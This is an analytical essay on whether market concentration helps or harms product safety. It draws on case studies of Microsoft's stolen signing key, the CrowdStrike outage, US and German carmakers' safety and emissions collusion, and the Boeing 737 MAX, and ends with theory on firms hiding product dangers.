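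The WannaCry and Petya attacks of 2017 show why security investment and damage should be considered separately. Jo notes that Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw they exploited in March, two months before WannaCry and three before Petya. The attacks still disrupted English hospitals and other essential services in several countries because many Windows computers remained unpatched.

### Microsoft's stolen key

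In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people who used Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is unusually good evidence about investment in security, because the board, a panel of US officials and private experts, interviewed Microsoft and its main competitors about their security practices.

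The hackers had a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to certify that a user had logged in. They could use it to forge that certification. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company stopped replacing such keys by hand after a large outage that year, and it hadn't finished an automatic replacement system. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open business and government accounts. The State Department detected the forgeries, which Microsoft had missed, by using activity logs that the department had paid extra for.

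The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that the company had given security investment too low a priority. It recommended that Microsoft consider putting security improvements ahead of new cloud features. Bill Gates had already told Microsoft's staff in 2002 to choose security over new features.

Microsoft could easily have afforded better protection, so the case counts against the idea that a large vendor's resources are enough to ensure good security. It is weaker evidence about monopoly, because Microsoft had large rivals in cloud computing. One of them, Google, kept a record of many of the login certificates it issued, which makes a forgery easier to spot, and replaced keys automatically where it could. The board traced such improvements to a wave of attacks in 2009 that hit Google.

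Competition did not force Microsoft to match these protections, perhaps because customers could not see how a cloud company handled its keys. Microsoft also left an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for six months, which made it harder for customers to judge the risk.

The damage came instead from the reach of a single key, which, combined with the second flaw, could open almost any Exchange Online account in the world. The board recommended limiting each key to one customer. A stolen key would then open only that customer's accounts, however large the supplier's market share.

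### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Its Falcon software watches for attacks from deep inside the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the main fault was a mismatch in the number of inputs the software handled. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March and withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

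By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that this was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Yet hospitals canceled appointments, television stations went off the air and airlines faced widespread disruption. CrowdStrike's share of all computers understated how much depended on it, because many of its customers ran essential services.

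Diversity of operating systems limited the damage, as Geer and colleagues had predicted. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. CrowdStrike could also have limited the damage by first sending the update to 1 percent of the computers that crashed and waiting for problems. About 85,000 would then have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of the company's Windows installations were back online by July 29.

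### Less time to install patches

AI has since made delays in patching more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have been giving more organizations access to models that can find and fix flaws on a large scale. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*, the head of information security at Bayer said software suppliers now expect attackers to exploit a flaw within hours instead of days. Companies had typically allowed a week or more to install a patch when the flaw was not known to be under attack.

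The number of repairs has also grown. Geer and colleagues complained in 2003 that Microsoft was issuing an essential patch every six days and that few users could keep up. In July 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 600 flaws, a monthly record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

Faster attacks make it more dangerous for vendors that share a flaw to release their patches days apart. They also make it harder to guard against a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, because a hospital that installs every patch within hours to limit attackers' time has less time to check whether the patch will crash its computers.

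## Automobiles: rivalry over safety and agreements to avoid it

In 1956 General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler sold about 95 percent of new cars in the United States. Their shares of 51, 28 and 16 percent give an HHI of about 3,600, which is more concentrated than a market of three equal-sized firms. The companies competed hard on styling and horsepower, but they barely competed on safety until the fall of 1955.

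### Ford's safety campaign

By then there was good evidence that cars could be much safer. *Seat Belts* (Ronan 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, describes research at Cornell University showing that being thrown from a car more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Ford compared 81 cars with seat belts to 81 without, matched by type of accident, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60 percent.

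Ford gave all its 1956 models stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the force of a crash. It offered seat belts and padding as options, at $25 for both. Putting five belts in every car would have cost about $37.5 million, more than Ford's advertising budget of $21.8 million. Ford spent a third of that budget promoting safety.

GM opposed seat belts and refused to help pay for the Cornell research, which Ford and Chrysler supported. In 1955 a committee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association, led by a GM engineer, concluded that belts were not essential and that carmakers should not offer them even as an option. If every company had followed this advice, none would have competed on belts. But Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and the association never published it. By late fall, with Ford advertising its belts, GM had decided to offer them too.

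GM's Chevrolet took a clear lead in sales around the end of 1955, and in late January Ford's management ordered a return to ads about style and performance. According to The Henry Ford museum's note on the campaign, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell".

Ronan disputes this. Ford's sales fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, but industry sales fell by 26.6 percent, and Ford's market share rose slightly. About one in seven Ford buyers ordered belts and 45 percent of the cars had padding, whereas only 4 percent of buyers had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford also ran short of belts because it wanted 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month for aircraft.

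The sales figures are inconclusive. Ford's share rose from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, then to 30.4 percent in 1957, after the company went back to selling style and power. The campaign evidently didn't ruin Ford, and a sizable minority of buyers would pay for safety. It is much less clear whether the campaign won many customers from GM.

*The Greatest Show of Love* (University of Illinois Archives, 2022) notes that people still debate why Ford gave up. The safety campaigner Ralph Nader wrote that GM executives had privately pressed Ford to stop, partly through former GM colleagues who then held senior jobs at Ford. Ronan repeats this account, but Ford was losing ground to Chevrolet, which could have been reason enough.

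GM's reported motive, a fear that talk of crashes would put people off driving, makes economic sense. With half the market, GM would have borne about half of any loss in sales. A small carmaker that advertised safety would have borne little of that loss and could have gained customers from its rivals. Concentration may therefore discourage firms from advertising safety even when some buyers want it.

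Ronan calculates that the ten-year delay in adopting seat belts caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. This is far too high, because it uses Ford's estimate that general adoption would save 20,000 lives a year, and installing belts did not get most people to wear them. As late as 1980, only about 11 percent of Americans did.

### Federal standards, airbags and crash tests

In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Nader accused carmakers of putting styling and sales ahead of their customers' lives. The following year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which allowed the federal government to set safety standards for all new cars. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division during the 1956 campaign, had warned colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did not act.

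By 1994, deaths per mile driven were less than a third of their late-1960s level. Not all of that fall was due to carmakers. By then, almost every state required people to wear seat belts, and roughly 60 percent did.

In 1973 GM cut its planned production of cars with airbags from 1 million to 150,000, and it eventually built only about 10,000. It blamed a lack of demand, but GM officials later acknowledged that the company had done too little to promote airbags. The seller was also partly responsible for the weak sales of the 1956 belts.

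Airbags later spread, and by 1992 more than half of new cars had at least one. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, attribute the growth to buyers' increasing willingness to pay as they learned from the media and friends how airbags performed in real crashes. They conclude that the market generally worked efficiently. But from the 1987 model year, a federal rule had required a growing share of new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Buyers' preferences may explain why carmakers chose airbags over automatic belts, but the rule gave carmakers a reason to install one or the other.

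Crash-test ratings, which the federal government began publishing in the late 1970s, should strengthen competition on safety by letting buyers compare cars. Buyers had needed similar help with early seat belts. In 1956 the testing organization Consumers Union found that 26 of 39 seat-belt brands failed its minimum standards, including belts sold as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. But a rating can mislead if a carmaker designs for the crash in the test and neglects other kinds.

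The effect of ratings is hard to separate from the effect of competition from imports. Japanese and European carmakers were taking a large share of the American market in the same decades, so concentration fell as safety became easier for buyers to judge. New regulations were also changing the design of cars, regardless of what buyers wanted.

More investment in safety may not bring an equal gain in safety. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely than others to get airbags and antilock brakes, but that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. This suggests that drivers used the extra protection to travel faster. If so, competition that gave buyers safer cars could have increased the danger to pedestrians.

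### The American pollution-control case

While they disagreed about seat belts, the American carmakers were cooperating on pollution control. A 1955 agreement let them use one another's pollution-control patents. Such an agreement can spread a good invention quickly, but it also prevents a company from gaining an advantage over its rivals by inventing something better.

The Justice Department sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969. The suit accused them of "hindering and delaying" pollution-control devices as far back as 1953, according to Time's *Autos: Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The court opinion in *United States v. Automobile*, published on vLex, describes an alleged conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing and installing the devices and in buying outsiders' patents on them.

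The companies settled the case that fall without admitting guilt, paying a fine or promising to do more research. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emissions technology. It also barred them from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emissions standards, as Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1982) explains.

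The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the accusations were true. Later private lawsuits did not establish how much time the industry had lost. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The American case is therefore weak evidence about how much harm such an agreement can do.

### The German carmakers' small tanks

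The evidence from Europe is much stronger, because the companies admitted taking part. On July 8, 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The technology sprays a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust, where it turns poisonous gases called nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The carmakers wanted a tank of AdBlue to last from one annual service to the next, so a smaller tank meant using less fluid per mile and cleaning the exhaust less thoroughly.

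The companies coordinated the size of the tanks and how far a car could travel between refills. According to EUbusiness, they also removed uncertainty about whether one of them would clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Customers therefore lost the chance to choose a less polluting car. The Commission dated the conduct from June 2009 to October 2014.

Volkswagen and BMW together paid €875 million. Daimler avoided a €727 million fine because it had revealed the cartel. CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion* reports that the companies defended the smaller tanks as part of an effort to make refilling convenient for customers, and that BMW pointed out that the case did not concern prices.

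*The car emission cleaning cartel*, an analysis by the law firm Ashurst, reports that the case was the first in which the Commission treated collusion to limit technical development as a cartel. Competitors may still cooperate to meet environmental goals if they do not restrict competition improperly. This distinction also matters for AI companies considering agreements on safety.

Firms can collude over pollution while competing on price. South Korea fined Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volkswagen about $33 million in 2023 for colluding over diesel emissions technology. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) found no sign that the German brands had colluded on car prices there, so a study of prices alone would have missed the agreement.

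### Why acting together paid

It isn't obvious why the three companies needed an agreement. A carmaker that fits larger tanks loses customers to its rivals, because its cars cost more to make and have less trunk space. Each company should therefore want the others to clean their exhaust more. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains the agreement by the penalties the companies expected for breaking emissions rules.

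Suppose one of three carmakers fits small tanks while the other two obey the rules. It gains €100 million in profit but expects €120 million in penalties, including fines, legal costs and damage to its reputation, so it would be better off obeying the rules. If all three fit small tanks, each might gain only €60 million, because none can take customers from the other two. But if acting together reduces each carmaker's expected penalties to €30 million, each still comes out €30 million ahead.

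More generally, let π be a firm's profit before penalties and K its expected penalty. A firm will join the agreement only if this leaves it at least as well off as it would be with no agreement. If it would not have fitted small tanks by itself, then having no agreement must be at least as good for it as breaking the rules alone. Together, these conditions imply

K(alone) − K(together) ≥ π(alone) − π(together).

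The right-hand side is positive because a firm that breaks the rules alone also takes customers from its rivals. For the condition to hold, the expected penalty must therefore be lower when the firms act together. In the example, it falls by €90 million, more than the €40 million in profit a firm gives up by cheating with the others instead of alone.

Alé-Chilet and colleagues give three reasons why the penalty might fall:

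- **Shared blame.** Customers have fewer untainted brands to turn to if several companies are caught. The damage to each firm's reputation would be 22 to 43 percent smaller than if it were caught alone.
- **Less reason to report a rival.** Between 25 and 47 percent of a lone violator's extra profit would have come from the other two companies. Once all three are breaking the rules, each has something to hide.
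- **Less suspicion.** A regulator may judge one company's tanks by comparing them with those of its competitors. If all the tanks are small, none stands out.

National governments may also hesitate to punish a whole industry that employs many people. The evidence comes from only one case, so it can't show how much each reason mattered.

The study measured the harm with a structural model of car sales in seven European countries from 2007 to 2018. The average AdBlue tank held about 16 liters, but meeting the emissions limit on the road would have required a tank of nearly 30 liters. In road tests, diesel cars that used AdBlue emitted about three times the limit on average. The Commission had accused the companies only of agreeing not to do better than the law required, and it had no authority to decide whether their cars met the emissions rules.

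Nobody knows what the carmakers would have done without the agreement, so the table shows its estimated effect, in billions of euros, for two possible cases. In one, the three companies would have used as much fluid, relative to fuel, as other carmakers did. In the other, the whole industry would have met the limit on the road.

| | Without the agreement, the three would have matched other carmakers | Without the agreement, all carmakers would have met the limit |
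|---|---|---|
| Profit of the three companies | +0.20 | +0.41 |
| Benefit to car buyers | +0.52 | +1.97 |
| Profit of other carmakers | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Damage to health | −2.18 | −7.89 |
| Net effect | −1.57 | −5.57 |

Ale-Chilet, Chen and colleagues give the same range for the net harm in the published version (2026). The exhaust harmed people who breathed it, while car buyers gained more than the companies did because the cars were cheaper to make and had more trunk space.

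The €875 million in fines exceeded the companies' estimated gain but was only slightly more than half the lowest estimate of the net harm. The Commission would have imposed about €2.7 billion without discounts for cooperation, settlement and the novelty of the case. Even a large fine deters only companies that expect to be caught. These companies kept written records of their discussions, which suggests they saw little risk of an antitrust case.

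### Whether crash safety is different

An agreement on crash safety might be harder to maintain, because a safer car protects the person who buys it. A carmaker that broke an agreement not to offer seat belts would gain the customers who wanted them, whereas a German carmaker that fitted larger tanks than agreed would have made its cars less attractive. That may help explain why the 1955 attempt to discourage belts failed while the German agreement lasted for years.

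But the difference depends on what buyers can see. Few car buyers knew the size of an AdBlue tank, and the researchers found no measurable demand for larger ones. Buyers might be just as unaware of a weakness deep in a car's frame, even though it endangers them, so a company would gain little by breaking an agreement not to fix it. Tobacco companies, for example, jointly suppressed research into a danger to their own customers.

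Carmakers could also profit from avoiding competition on safety features that customers do notice. Part of the gain from being first to add an airbag comes from taking customers from rivals, and that part disappears once every company has one, so carmakers would have a reason to agree to wait. They might therefore collude over crash safety even though buyers benefit from it, but the emissions cases don't prove that they would.

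Merging the carmakers would not solve the problem, because a monopoly could choose a small tank without anyone's agreement. It would also have no competitor to report it, and regulators could not compare its tanks with another company's. According to Alé-Chilet and colleagues, Volkswagen's separate emissions-test fraud came to light in the United States because independent investigators wanted to know how the company had sold clean diesel cars when American carmakers had not.

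## The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and its European rival Airbus make about 90 percent of the world's new airliners. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board.

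The main source on how this happened is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. The investigation gathered about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

### New engines on an old design

In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that Boeing would probably build a new small aircraft by the end of the decade. He saw no good business case for putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. But American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, was preparing a large order from Airbus. In July it ordered 260 Airbus jets, half of them A320neos. It also agreed to buy 100 737s of the existing design and 100 with new engines, if Boeing went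 ahead with that version. Boeing launched the MAX six weeks later. One industry analyst estimated that developing a new aircraft would have cost about $10 billion, compared with $3 billion for putting new engines on the 737.

Airlines also wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

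This goal affected safety features. In 2013 a Boeing engineer proposed a backup system that would calculate the aircraft's speed, which pilots could compare with the measured speed. Managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines farther forward and higher on the wings. This made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

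MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When the sensor reported a dangerously large angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could push a normally flying aircraft toward the ground, and do so again each time the pilots corrected it.

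The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them, so it couldn't detect a false reading by comparing the two. Boeing accepted this design because it assumed pilots would quickly recognize and correct a false activation. It also did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA.

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds. Boeing had evidence that this was too optimistic, as the table shows. Some of the employees who knew about this evidence were authorized representatives, Boeing staff the FAA allows to check designs on its behalf.

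| Date | What happened at Boeing | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid "a greater certification and training impact" | An authorized representative agreed to the plan, apparently without telling the FAA |
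| March 2016 | Managers gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed | Hours later the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the change |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, staff raised concerns about false sensor readings and repeated activation | The authorized representative who raised concerns did not pass them on to the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | The FAA and airlines learned of this only after the first crash |

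The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two actions of March 2016. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after making MCAS more powerful. The chief project engineer, who had approved the change, later said he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention cutting the power. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people.

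In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. On March 10, 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

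Some commentators blamed the pilots. In *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?*, the aviation journalist Geoffrey Thomas (2020) pointed to training records suggesting that Lion Air's co-pilot did not understand stalls. Better pilots might have saved one or both aircraft. But both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours' experience on 737s, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual they used.

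### Rivalry with Airbus

If rivalry made the MAX less safe, we would expect to find that Boeing changed its plans in response to Airbus and then sacrificed safety to save time or money. The change of plans fits the dates well, since Boeing dropped its preference for a new aircraft within weeks of American Airlines' order.

There is also good evidence of cost and schedule pressure. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the MAX's electronics and considered cutting 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Boeing later gave the chief project engineer stock options for keeping to the schedule, and gave its technical pilots an award for their work on training that did not require a simulator.

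The House committee listed "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo as its first theme. Thomas objects that the committee relied too heavily on general newspapers and based this finding partly on a *New York Times* article. He argues that Boeing had plenty of time, because the MAX took five years to develop, longer than the entirely new 747 or 777. He adds that Boeing's annual profit rose from about $3.3 billion when it launched the MAX to just over $5 billion at the plane's first flight.

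The complaint about sources is partly fair, because the committee cites the *Times* for its first theme and for its account of a phone call in which American's chief executive warned Boeing about the Airbus order. But the evidence for the cuts in testing and the plan to play down MCAS comes from Boeing's own records, and Southwest described its discount clause in a letter to the committee. The evidence that Boeing put cost and schedule ahead of safety is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did so because of Airbus.

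Boeing's profits count against the idea that it was too poor to invest in safety. From 2013 to 2019 it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends. This weakens the argument that firms with fewer rivals will be safer because they have more money. Boeing may still have faced competitive pressure, because a rich company can fear losing its best customers. The 737 MAX earned an estimated $12 million to $15 million per aircraft before the crashes, while Boeing's other main airliner program, the 787, had run up losses of more than $26 billion by early 2015.

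Boeing's choices ultimately lost it money. By January 2020 the company put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, about 49 times the largest discount it could have owed Southwest. If Boeing stood to save only that discount, risking such a loss would have made financial sense only if its probability was below about 2 percent. Boeing had other customers to consider, so the true threshold was probably higher. But the records suggest that its staff misjudged the danger rather than knowingly accepting it. When an engineer asked in 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he didn't think so.

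Rivalry can't fully explain the crashes either. Airbus was in the same rivalry and had also put new engines on an old design, but it did not have two crashes like these.

### The merger with McDonnell Douglas

Another explanation is that Boeing's priority shifted from engineering to financial targets after it merged with McDonnell Douglas, a rival American aircraft maker, in 1997. If so, other aircraft that Boeing developed after the merger should have similar problems.

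Harry Stonecipher, who led McDonnell Douglas before becoming Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change Boeing's culture so that the company was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Current and former employees told the House committee that costs and schedules had gradually taken priority over technical and safety concerns. The 787 provides some further evidence of this shift. Regulators grounded it in 2013 after two battery incidents, and investigators found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and the FAA had overseen the company poorly, much as the committee later found with the MAX.

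This evidence has clear limits. The employees had chosen to contact the committee, and most of their accounts were recollections from after the crashes. Many other things could have changed in the fourteen years between the merger and the launch of the MAX. Thomas also notes that Boeing developed several aircraft in this period, including long-range versions of the 777, that had not had a fatal accident by 2020. The spending on share buybacks shows that Boeing could have paid for more testing or a new aircraft, but not that it would have done so without the merger.

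The merger removed a competitor and changed who ran Boeing at the same time, so even if it weakened safety, that would not show that concentration was the cause. Different managers might have kept the old priorities in an equally concentrated market.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA relies on aircraft makers' own employees for much of its certification work. This system may have contributed to the crashes, because Boeing's authorized representatives knew about dangers that the FAA did not. At least four knew that the test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

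The rules were also weak. Boeing was not required to disclose the simulator result, and a draft FAA review after the first crash found that the company had complied with the regulations on MCAS. The FAA also made serious mistakes without relying on Boeing's representatives. It estimated that there could be 15 more crashes, yet let the MAX keep flying. In other cases, FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

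Thomas blames Congress for encouraging delegation by underfunding the FAA, and points out that the same system had approved many safe aircraft. Delegation is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. It helps explain why nobody stopped Boeing from using a dangerous design, but not why Boeing chose it.

The House committee described the FAA's failures as regulatory capture, which is what Frazier expects in an industry with few companies. The FAA might find it easier to stand up to one of ten aircraft makers than to the only large American one. But the committee did not compare Boeing with companies in a less concentrated industry, so its investigation can't show whether the number of companies mattered.

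### Customers with only one other supplier

The duopoly may also have made Boeing careless by leaving airlines too little power to punish it. If so, we would expect Boeing to have kept most of its customers even after they learned how dangerous the MAX had been.

Investors hardly reacted to the first crash. Boeing's shares traded at $383 three weeks before it and $440 shortly before the second. By December 2019, after almost nine months of grounding, they had fallen to $355. The much larger fall in 2020 was mostly due to the pandemic. Boeing paid heavily for the crashes, but largely because governments grounded the aircraft, not because airlines switched to Airbus.

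In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, tore off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff. The pilots landed safely. Boeing lost more than $9 billion in market value by early the following Monday afternoon, as Daniel (2024) reported in *Boeing’s market cap takes a $9 billion hit*. Analysts at Bank of America still recommended buying the shares. They expected Boeing to lose few orders because aircraft were scarce and Airbus, the only other main supplier, was already working at full capacity. But they warned that further problems could eventually reduce Boeing's sales.

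Later orders suggest the analysts were right about the near term. In October 2026 Boeing received 165 orders and no cancellations, its best October since 1997, according to Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026). The MAX accounted for 150 of these, although one leasing company, Avolon, placed 140.

Boeing had delivered 524 aircraft by the end of that month. Airbus had delivered 621, according to *Airbus muss bis Jahresende noch rund 250 Jets ausliefern*, a report by the German trade site airliners.de. Airbus therefore had 54 percent of the two companies' combined deliveries. An earlier, undated estimate by AirInsight, an aviation consultancy, had put Airbus's share at about 60 percent, so Boeing seems to have regained some share.

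Airlines that wanted to leave Boeing would still have to wait. Airbus needed to deliver at least 160 aircraft in December 2026 to meet its annual target, well above its monthly record of 138 (Corry, 2026, *Airbus needs 160 to 166 aircraft deliveries in December*).

Deliveries are an imperfect measure of demand because they also depend on how fast each company can build. The FAA restricted 737 production after the door-plug failure. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line and increase production. A shortage of wings was also slowing production. Boeing's smaller share may therefore reflect regulation and supply problems more than any reluctance to buy its aircraft.

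Regulators also required improvements that customers had not. The FAA approved the largest version of the MAX, the 737-10, in October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Boeing (2026) says the 737-10 has an improved angle-of-attack system.

The courts have punished Boeing only in part. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case over the crashes at the Justice Department's request, though he made clear that he disagreed, as Wicho (2025) reports in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*. In August 2026 Boeing admitted in a public courtroom that it was fully responsible for the Ethiopian Airlines crash, according to Finn (2026) in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels vindicated*.

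That month a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the crash (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). If the families of all 346 victims received as much, the total would be about $10 billion, roughly half of Boeing's estimate of what the crashes had cost it by January 2020.

Shareholders have had less success in court. A US appeals court ruled that they can no longer sue as a class over safety claims Boeing made before the door-plug failure (Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026). A Delaware court dismissed a separate suit that sought to hold directors and officers responsible for the problems behind that failure (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

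All this supports the view that airlines had little power to punish Boeing after the crashes, but it is weaker evidence about why Boeing designed the MAX as it did. The company's records show managers worrying that airlines would object to the cost of training, rather than reassuring themselves that airlines would have to stay. Airlines could bargain over training, which they could see and had to pay for, but not over a software flaw that Boeing hadn't told them about. A third supplier would have given airlines another option after the crashes, but they still would not have known about MCAS beforehand.

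### Too much rivalry or too little

The same duopoly may have exposed Boeing to strong competition before it sold the MAX and protected it afterward. In 2011 American Airlines could credibly threaten to buy from Airbus because it was ordering aircraft for delivery years later. After the crashes, airlines that needed aircraft soon had much less choice because Airbus had few to spare.

It isn't clear whether more or fewer rivals would have prevented the crashes. A monopolist would not have had to respond to the A320neo and might have taken the time to design a new aircraft. Or it might have kept selling the older 737, or built the MAX anyway to save $7 billion. Airlines would still have paid more for an aircraft that didn't require simulator training, so even a monopolist would have had a reason to avoid that requirement. With three or four makers, airlines could have switched away from Boeing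 more easily after the first crash, but Boeing would also have had more rivals to keep up with in 2011.

The four explanations may also depend on one another. Rivalry could have made Boeing hurry, Boeing's financial priorities could have shaped which costs it cut, and the FAA's reliance on Boeing's staff could have let the results go unnoticed. Removing any one of these might have prevented the crashes. If so, it makes little sense to divide the blame among them.

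Comparing Boeing with Airbus can't show the effect of concentration, because both companies sell in the same market. Researchers would need to compare similar aircraft programs in markets with different numbers of manufacturers, but large airliners sell in a single world market, which has had the same two main manufacturers since 1997.

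## Dominant companies that hid the dangers of their products

When a seller keeps quiet about a danger, as Boeing did about the 737 MAX's MCAS software, buyers can in theory protect themselves by treating the silence as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) developed this argument, which implies that nearly every firm will voluntarily reveal how dangerous its product is.

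### Why silence should not pay

Suppose four firms sell similar products whose expected harm to a buyer is $0, $10, $20 and $30. Buyers know the four figures but not which firm each belongs to. If every firm stays silent, buyers assume the average harm, $15, and pay that much less than they would for a harmless product. The two safest firms can charge more by proving how safe they are, so they do. Buyers then know that a silent firm's product has an expected harm of either $20 or $30, and they pay $25 less for it. The $20 firm can now charge more by proving its figure too. That leaves only the $30 firm silent, so buyers can infer how dangerous its product is.

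A monopolist would be under the same pressure if its customers were this suspicious. But real firms often act as if they benefit from hiding information. In 1998 the US National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule that would make restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. Opposing the rule would have been pointless if diners already assumed the worst of any restaurant that hid its grade.

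Silence can be profitable partly because a silent firm may not know how dangerous its product is. Suppose each of the four firms has a 50 percent chance of having tested its product, and a firm that hasn't tested can't prove it. Buyers then pay only about $18 less for a silent firm's product, so the $20 and $30 firms both do better by hiding their results. A firm that expects bad results may prefer not to test at all.

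Customers who have never heard of a danger won't be suspicious when a company doesn't mention it. Li, Peitz and Zhao model a monopolist whose product contains an ingredient that may be harmful, and some customers don't know this. The firm is more likely to advertise the facts if its product is relatively safe and if many customers already know about the ingredient.

Competition should help most when a rival has a safer product, because it then has a reason to warn a competitor's customers. It helps much less if every rival's product has the same hazard, because a warning about one then applies to all of them. And if the people in danger are bystanders who don't buy the product, their suspicions don't lower its price.

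### Cigarettes

Between 1952 and 1954, American cigarette companies competed over health by advertising that their own brands protected the smoker. These advertisements also reminded smokers that they needed protection. According to *Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, they were partly responsible for an unprecedented fall in cigarette consumption per person in 1953 and 1954.

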